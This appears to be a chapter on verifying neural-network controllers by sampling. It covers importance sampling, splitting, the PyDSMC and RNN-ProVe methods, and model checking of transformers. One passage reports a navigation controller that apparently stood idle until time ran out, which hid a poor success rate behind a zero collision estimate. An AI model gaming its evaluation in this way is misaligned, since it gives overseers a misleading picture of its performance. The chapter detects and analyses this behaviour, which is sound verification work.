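
### Properties without a time limit

A simulation has to stop, and a property about all future time may still be undecided when it does. Daca and colleagues illustrate this with a small Markov chain. Half of all runs reach a target state r, and the rest end up alternating between two other states, t and u. If u also had a very unlikely exit to r, those runs would eventually take it, and the chance of reaching r would be 1 instead of ½. An observer who saw a run visit t and u several times could miss this exit and wrongly conclude that the run would never reach r.

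Observation alone cannot rule out such an exit, because its probability could be arbitrarily small. Daca and colleagues therefore assume a known lower limit on the probability of any transition that exists. If that limit is 0.01 and a run has left each of t and u 500 times without leaving the pair, the chance of having missed an exit is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. The program can then stop the run and count it as never reaching r. Because a run may pass through several groups of states that look closed, the full method raises the required number of visits each time it finds a new group.

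This works well only when a loop soon settles into a few joint states. A sensor that fails once in a million readings lowers the limit to 10⁻⁶, and 99 per cent confidence then requires about 4.6 million visits to each state. A recurrent network with dozens of hidden values may never visit the same joint state twice. In a deterministic loop, however, one repeated joint state is enough, as it was for the robot in the five-cell corridor.

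Daca and colleagues list other methods, some of which need the number of states as well as the smallest transition probability, while others need the complete diagram of which states lead to which. Properties with a fixed time limit can be checked without any of this information.

A proof can also bound what happens after a sampled run has to stop. For the robot on the endless walkway, which slips towards the drop with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves away from it, the supermartingale bounds the chance of ever falling from position x by (1/9)ˣ. A program can simulate each run until the robot either falls or reaches position 10. From there, the chance of a later fall is below 1 in 3 billion, so the share of sampled runs that fall is almost exactly the share that would ever fall. Calculating this bound requires the loop's rule, which the runs do not supply.

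### Rare failures

Ordinary sampling needs a very large number of runs when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability of about one in a million to within 10 per cent of its value, at 95 per cent confidence, takes roughly 380 million runs, nearly all of which end without a failure.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. A program changes the probabilities of the environment's random events and runs the loop repeatedly. Each run that fails gets a weight equal to its original probability divided by its probability after the change, and every other run gets a weight of zero. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the original failure probability.

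Suppose the robot on the walkway starts at position 10. Its chance of ever falling is (1/9)¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion, so ordinary sampling is hopeless. If we swap the two probabilities, the robot moves towards the drop nine times in ten and is certain to fall, after 12.5 steps on average. Every run that falls contains exactly ten more moves towards the drop than away from it. The other moves cancel in pairs when we calculate the weight, which leaves

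(0.1/0.9)¹⁰ = (1/9)¹⁰

Every run has this same weight, so a single run gives the exact answer.

This example is ideal because we knew which change to make. In general the weights vary, and a poorly chosen change can give a worse estimate than no change. If failures can happen in two ways and the change makes one common and the other even rarer, thousands of runs may produce a stable estimate that leaves out the second. A sound interval also requires a limit on the weights, for the same reason that an interval for an average cost requires a limit on the cost of a run.

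Splitting divides the path to failure into stages without changing the probabilities. For the robot, the stages can be positions 9, 8, 7 and so on down to the drop at 0. A program starts 1,000 runs at position 10 and saves the joint state of each run that reaches position 9, about 111 in all. (A run that gets 20 places further from the drop can count as lost, with negligible error.) It then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states, records how many reach position 8, and repeats this for each remaining stage. Multiplying the ten observed shares gives an estimate of the probability of reaching the drop. The estimate is typically off by about 28 per cent, which is good for an event this rare after 10,000 short runs.

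Splitting requires a simulator that can save and restore the complete joint state, including the network's hidden state, and a measure of how close a run is to failure. It does not require knowing the environment's probabilities. Distance from a drop is an obvious measure, but it can miss the danger when a recurrent controller has a wrong memory that has no visible effect until much later. Splitting doesn't help with a failure that happens in one improbable step, such as a sudden loss of power, because there are no intermediate stages to save.

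### Deep statistical model checking and PyDSMC

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of sampling to neural controllers. The method starts from a formal model of the environment that leaves the choice of action open. At each step, the network takes the current state and returns the action to carry out. The network and the model together form a Markov chain, which an existing program called modes can sample.

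The main test problem was Racetrack, in which a vehicle on a grid has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall. It can change its speed by at most one unit along each axis per step, and on a slippery track the change sometimes fails to take effect. The networks had no memory and chose among nine accelerations. Sampling runs from different starting positions produced maps of where on the track a network was likely to crash. Some networks were very unsafe, although the usual measures of training success had not shown this.

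*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that this approach needs an executable formal model of the task, but no access to the inside of the network. Most simulators used in machine learning are ordinary programs without such a model. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues removed this requirement in *PyDSMC* (2026). Their tool, presented in August 2025, works with any simulator that follows Gymnasium, a widely used standard for connecting controllers to environments.

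In the first comparison, sampled estimates and training curves mostly disagreed by more than their stated uncertainty. Training curves plot the average score during training, and many papers report them instead of sampled estimates. They include deliberate random exploration and mix results from successive versions of the network. On two tasks, the version with the highest point on its training curve performed well below the best available version.

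The tool can also check properties that the score doesn't show. A controller for a navigation task reached its goal in 49 per cent of runs and had an estimated collision probability of 0, but its runs lasted 112 steps on average. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stood still until time ran out. A running "cheetah" had an average total reward of about 3,247, but 0.9 per cent of its runs ended with a negative total.

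By default, PyDSMC uses textbook intervals, which need fewer runs but are not sound. For the collision probability in the navigation task, it reported an interval from 0.0 to 0.0 and treated 1,000 runs as enough to reach the required precision. However, the exact interval for 1,000 runs without a collision extends to 0.37 per cent. The tool also offers sound methods, which are the better choice for users who care about rare failures.

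### RNN-ProVe: sampling memories

For recurrent controllers, Marzari and Marchesini sample hidden states instead of runs. They fix a situation, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle, and estimate how many of the hidden states the robot could have arrived with would make it choose a bad action.

Calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem of counting a puzzle's solutions when each solution is easy to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. The proof builds on the construction that turns a logical formula into a network. With the observation fixed, one step of a recurrent network is an ordinary function of its hidden state, so measuring the region of hidden states that lead to a bad action can amount to counting the ways to make a formula true.

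Sampling avoids this difficulty by accepting a small error, but drawing hidden states at random from their whole range includes many that no history could produce. Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, tries to filter these out:

1. While the controller trains, the program records the hidden states that occur in each situation.
2. It trains a second network, the feasibility classifier, to judge whether a given hidden state could occur in a given situation.
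3. It draws hidden states at random and keeps those that the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the controller for one step from each of these and counts the bad actions.

The method was tested on robots that had to cross a grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. The table gives the average share of hidden states that led to a collision. Each sampling method used a million random draws, and the exact solver used the same classifier as RNN-ProVe.

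| Grid | Random hidden states | RNN-ProVe | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.43% |
| 8 by 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% |
| 16 by 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | no result in 45 minutes |

On the smallest grid, about 13 per cent of the random states passed the filter, and the estimate was about 17 times as high without the filter. RNN-ProVe took less than a tenth of a second in each case, while the exact solver took nearly four minutes on the smallest grid and more than 17 minutes on the next. The method also works for several controllers at once. In a task where two robots have to push a box together, the worse of the two failed to push in 1 to 2 per cent of accepted memories.

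Each of these percentages concerns a single action in a fixed situation and gives every accepted hidden state equal weight, however often it arises, so it is not the probability of a collision during a run. A controller with 13 per cent bad states might almost never collide if those states are very rare in practice, or might collide in most runs if they are common. Estimating how often it collides would require sampling whole runs.

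The guarantee also depends on the classifier. Marzari and Marchesini measure its error on recorded examples held back from its training, then apply it to hidden states drawn from the entire range. The classifier can be much less accurate on these unfamiliar states than on the recorded examples. It may also reject a hidden state that occurs in later use but never occurred in training, because it has no example of that state. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on what training covered.

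Even if the measured error did carry over, it could change the result by more than the stated margin. The theorem measures the bad region as a share of the whole range of hidden values, but the reported percentages are shares of the accepted states. On the 16 by 16 grid, the classifier's error was 1.64 per cent, and it accepted 127,015 of a million states. In the worst case, all 16,400 errors would be rejected states that were really possible and led to a collision. The true share of possible states that lead to a collision would then be about 12 per cent, whereas the paper reports 0.79 per cent with a margin of 2.61 points.

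Measuring memories by volume has another problem. A robot on a grid can receive only finitely many different observations, so it has only finitely many possible histories of any given length. The hidden states these histories produce are separate points with no volume. A random draw will almost never hit one exactly, so the states that pass the filter only resemble real ones.

The best evidence for the classifier comes from the 4 by 4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could also determine exactly which memories were possible. Using that exact set, the solver gave 1.44 per cent, very close to RNN-ProVe's result. On the 8 by 8 grid, both methods relied on the same classifier, so their agreement supports the sampling but not the classifier.

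### What an extracted rule adds

Sampling works without the transition function, so extracting the function is worthwhile only if it has other benefits. One is speed, because looking up an entry in a table is usually much faster than running a network. But faster runs are of little use if the extracted controller behaves differently from the original, which can happen even when fidelity is high. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) therefore recommends comparing a learned controller with the expert it copies by their results over simulated runs rather than by how often they choose the same action.

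Paired runs make this comparison more precise. A program gives the network and the extracted rule the same starting state and random disturbances, then checks whether both runs end the same way. Suppose a calculation shows that the extracted rule fails in exactly 2 per cent of runs, and both runs end the same way in all 1,000 pairs tested. With 95 per cent confidence, the outcomes differ in at most 0.3 per cent of pairs, so the network's failure rate lies between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. Running the network alone 1,000 times and seeing 20 failures would give a range of 1.2 to 3.1 per cent.

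The exact figure for the extracted rule can be calculated when the rule and the environment model are small enough, as with the controllers that Hudák and colleagues extracted. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) uses the program Storm to calculate exact figures for controllers without memory. The calculation covers every run of the model, including the rare ones, and can handle runs with no time limit.

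An extracted model can also show the most likely way to fail. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) studied transformers, the networks behind large language models, which write a sequence one token at a time. One of the transformers they studied plans the manufacturing steps for a metal part. For each input, a program follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5 per cent, builds a Markov chain from these tokens, and assigns the remaining probability to a separate state. The chance that the network produces a valid plan is at least the total probability of the valid plans in the chain, and at most that total plus the probability in the separate state.

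A version of this network that scored 100 per cent on its test still gave more than 9 per cent of its probability to plans other than the one it would normally choose. A user who sampled plans from it would sometimes get one of these. To find the most probable plan that breaks a rule, the program gives each step of probability p a length of −log p and searches for the shortest path to a violation. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most probable one. If the search finds no violation, the sequences set aside may still contain one. These sequences had at most 20 steps, but the same search works on the Markov chain of an extracted controller and its environment.

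Extraction can help most with rare failures, because it can show how to change the probabilities for importance sampling. Let v(s) be the chance of eventually failing from joint state s. The ideal change multiplies the probability of each step from s to s′ by v(s′)/v(s). On the walkway, v is (1/9)ˣ, so the probability of a step towards the drop is multiplied by nine, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability of a step away is divided by nine, from 0.9 to 0.1. This is the same swap that gave the exact answer.

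Nobody knows v for the real network, but a program can calculate it for a small extracted model and use the result to steer runs of the network. The weights then correct for the steering. As long as the steering leaves every failing run possible, the estimate for the network is right on average even if the extracted model is wrong. A poor model makes the estimate more variable, so it takes more runs to reach the same precision.

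A partial extraction can guide testing without any such calculation. For example, the description of the Sokoban network shows that its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares. A tester who knows this can focus on levels that require longer paths, which might be rare among random levels.
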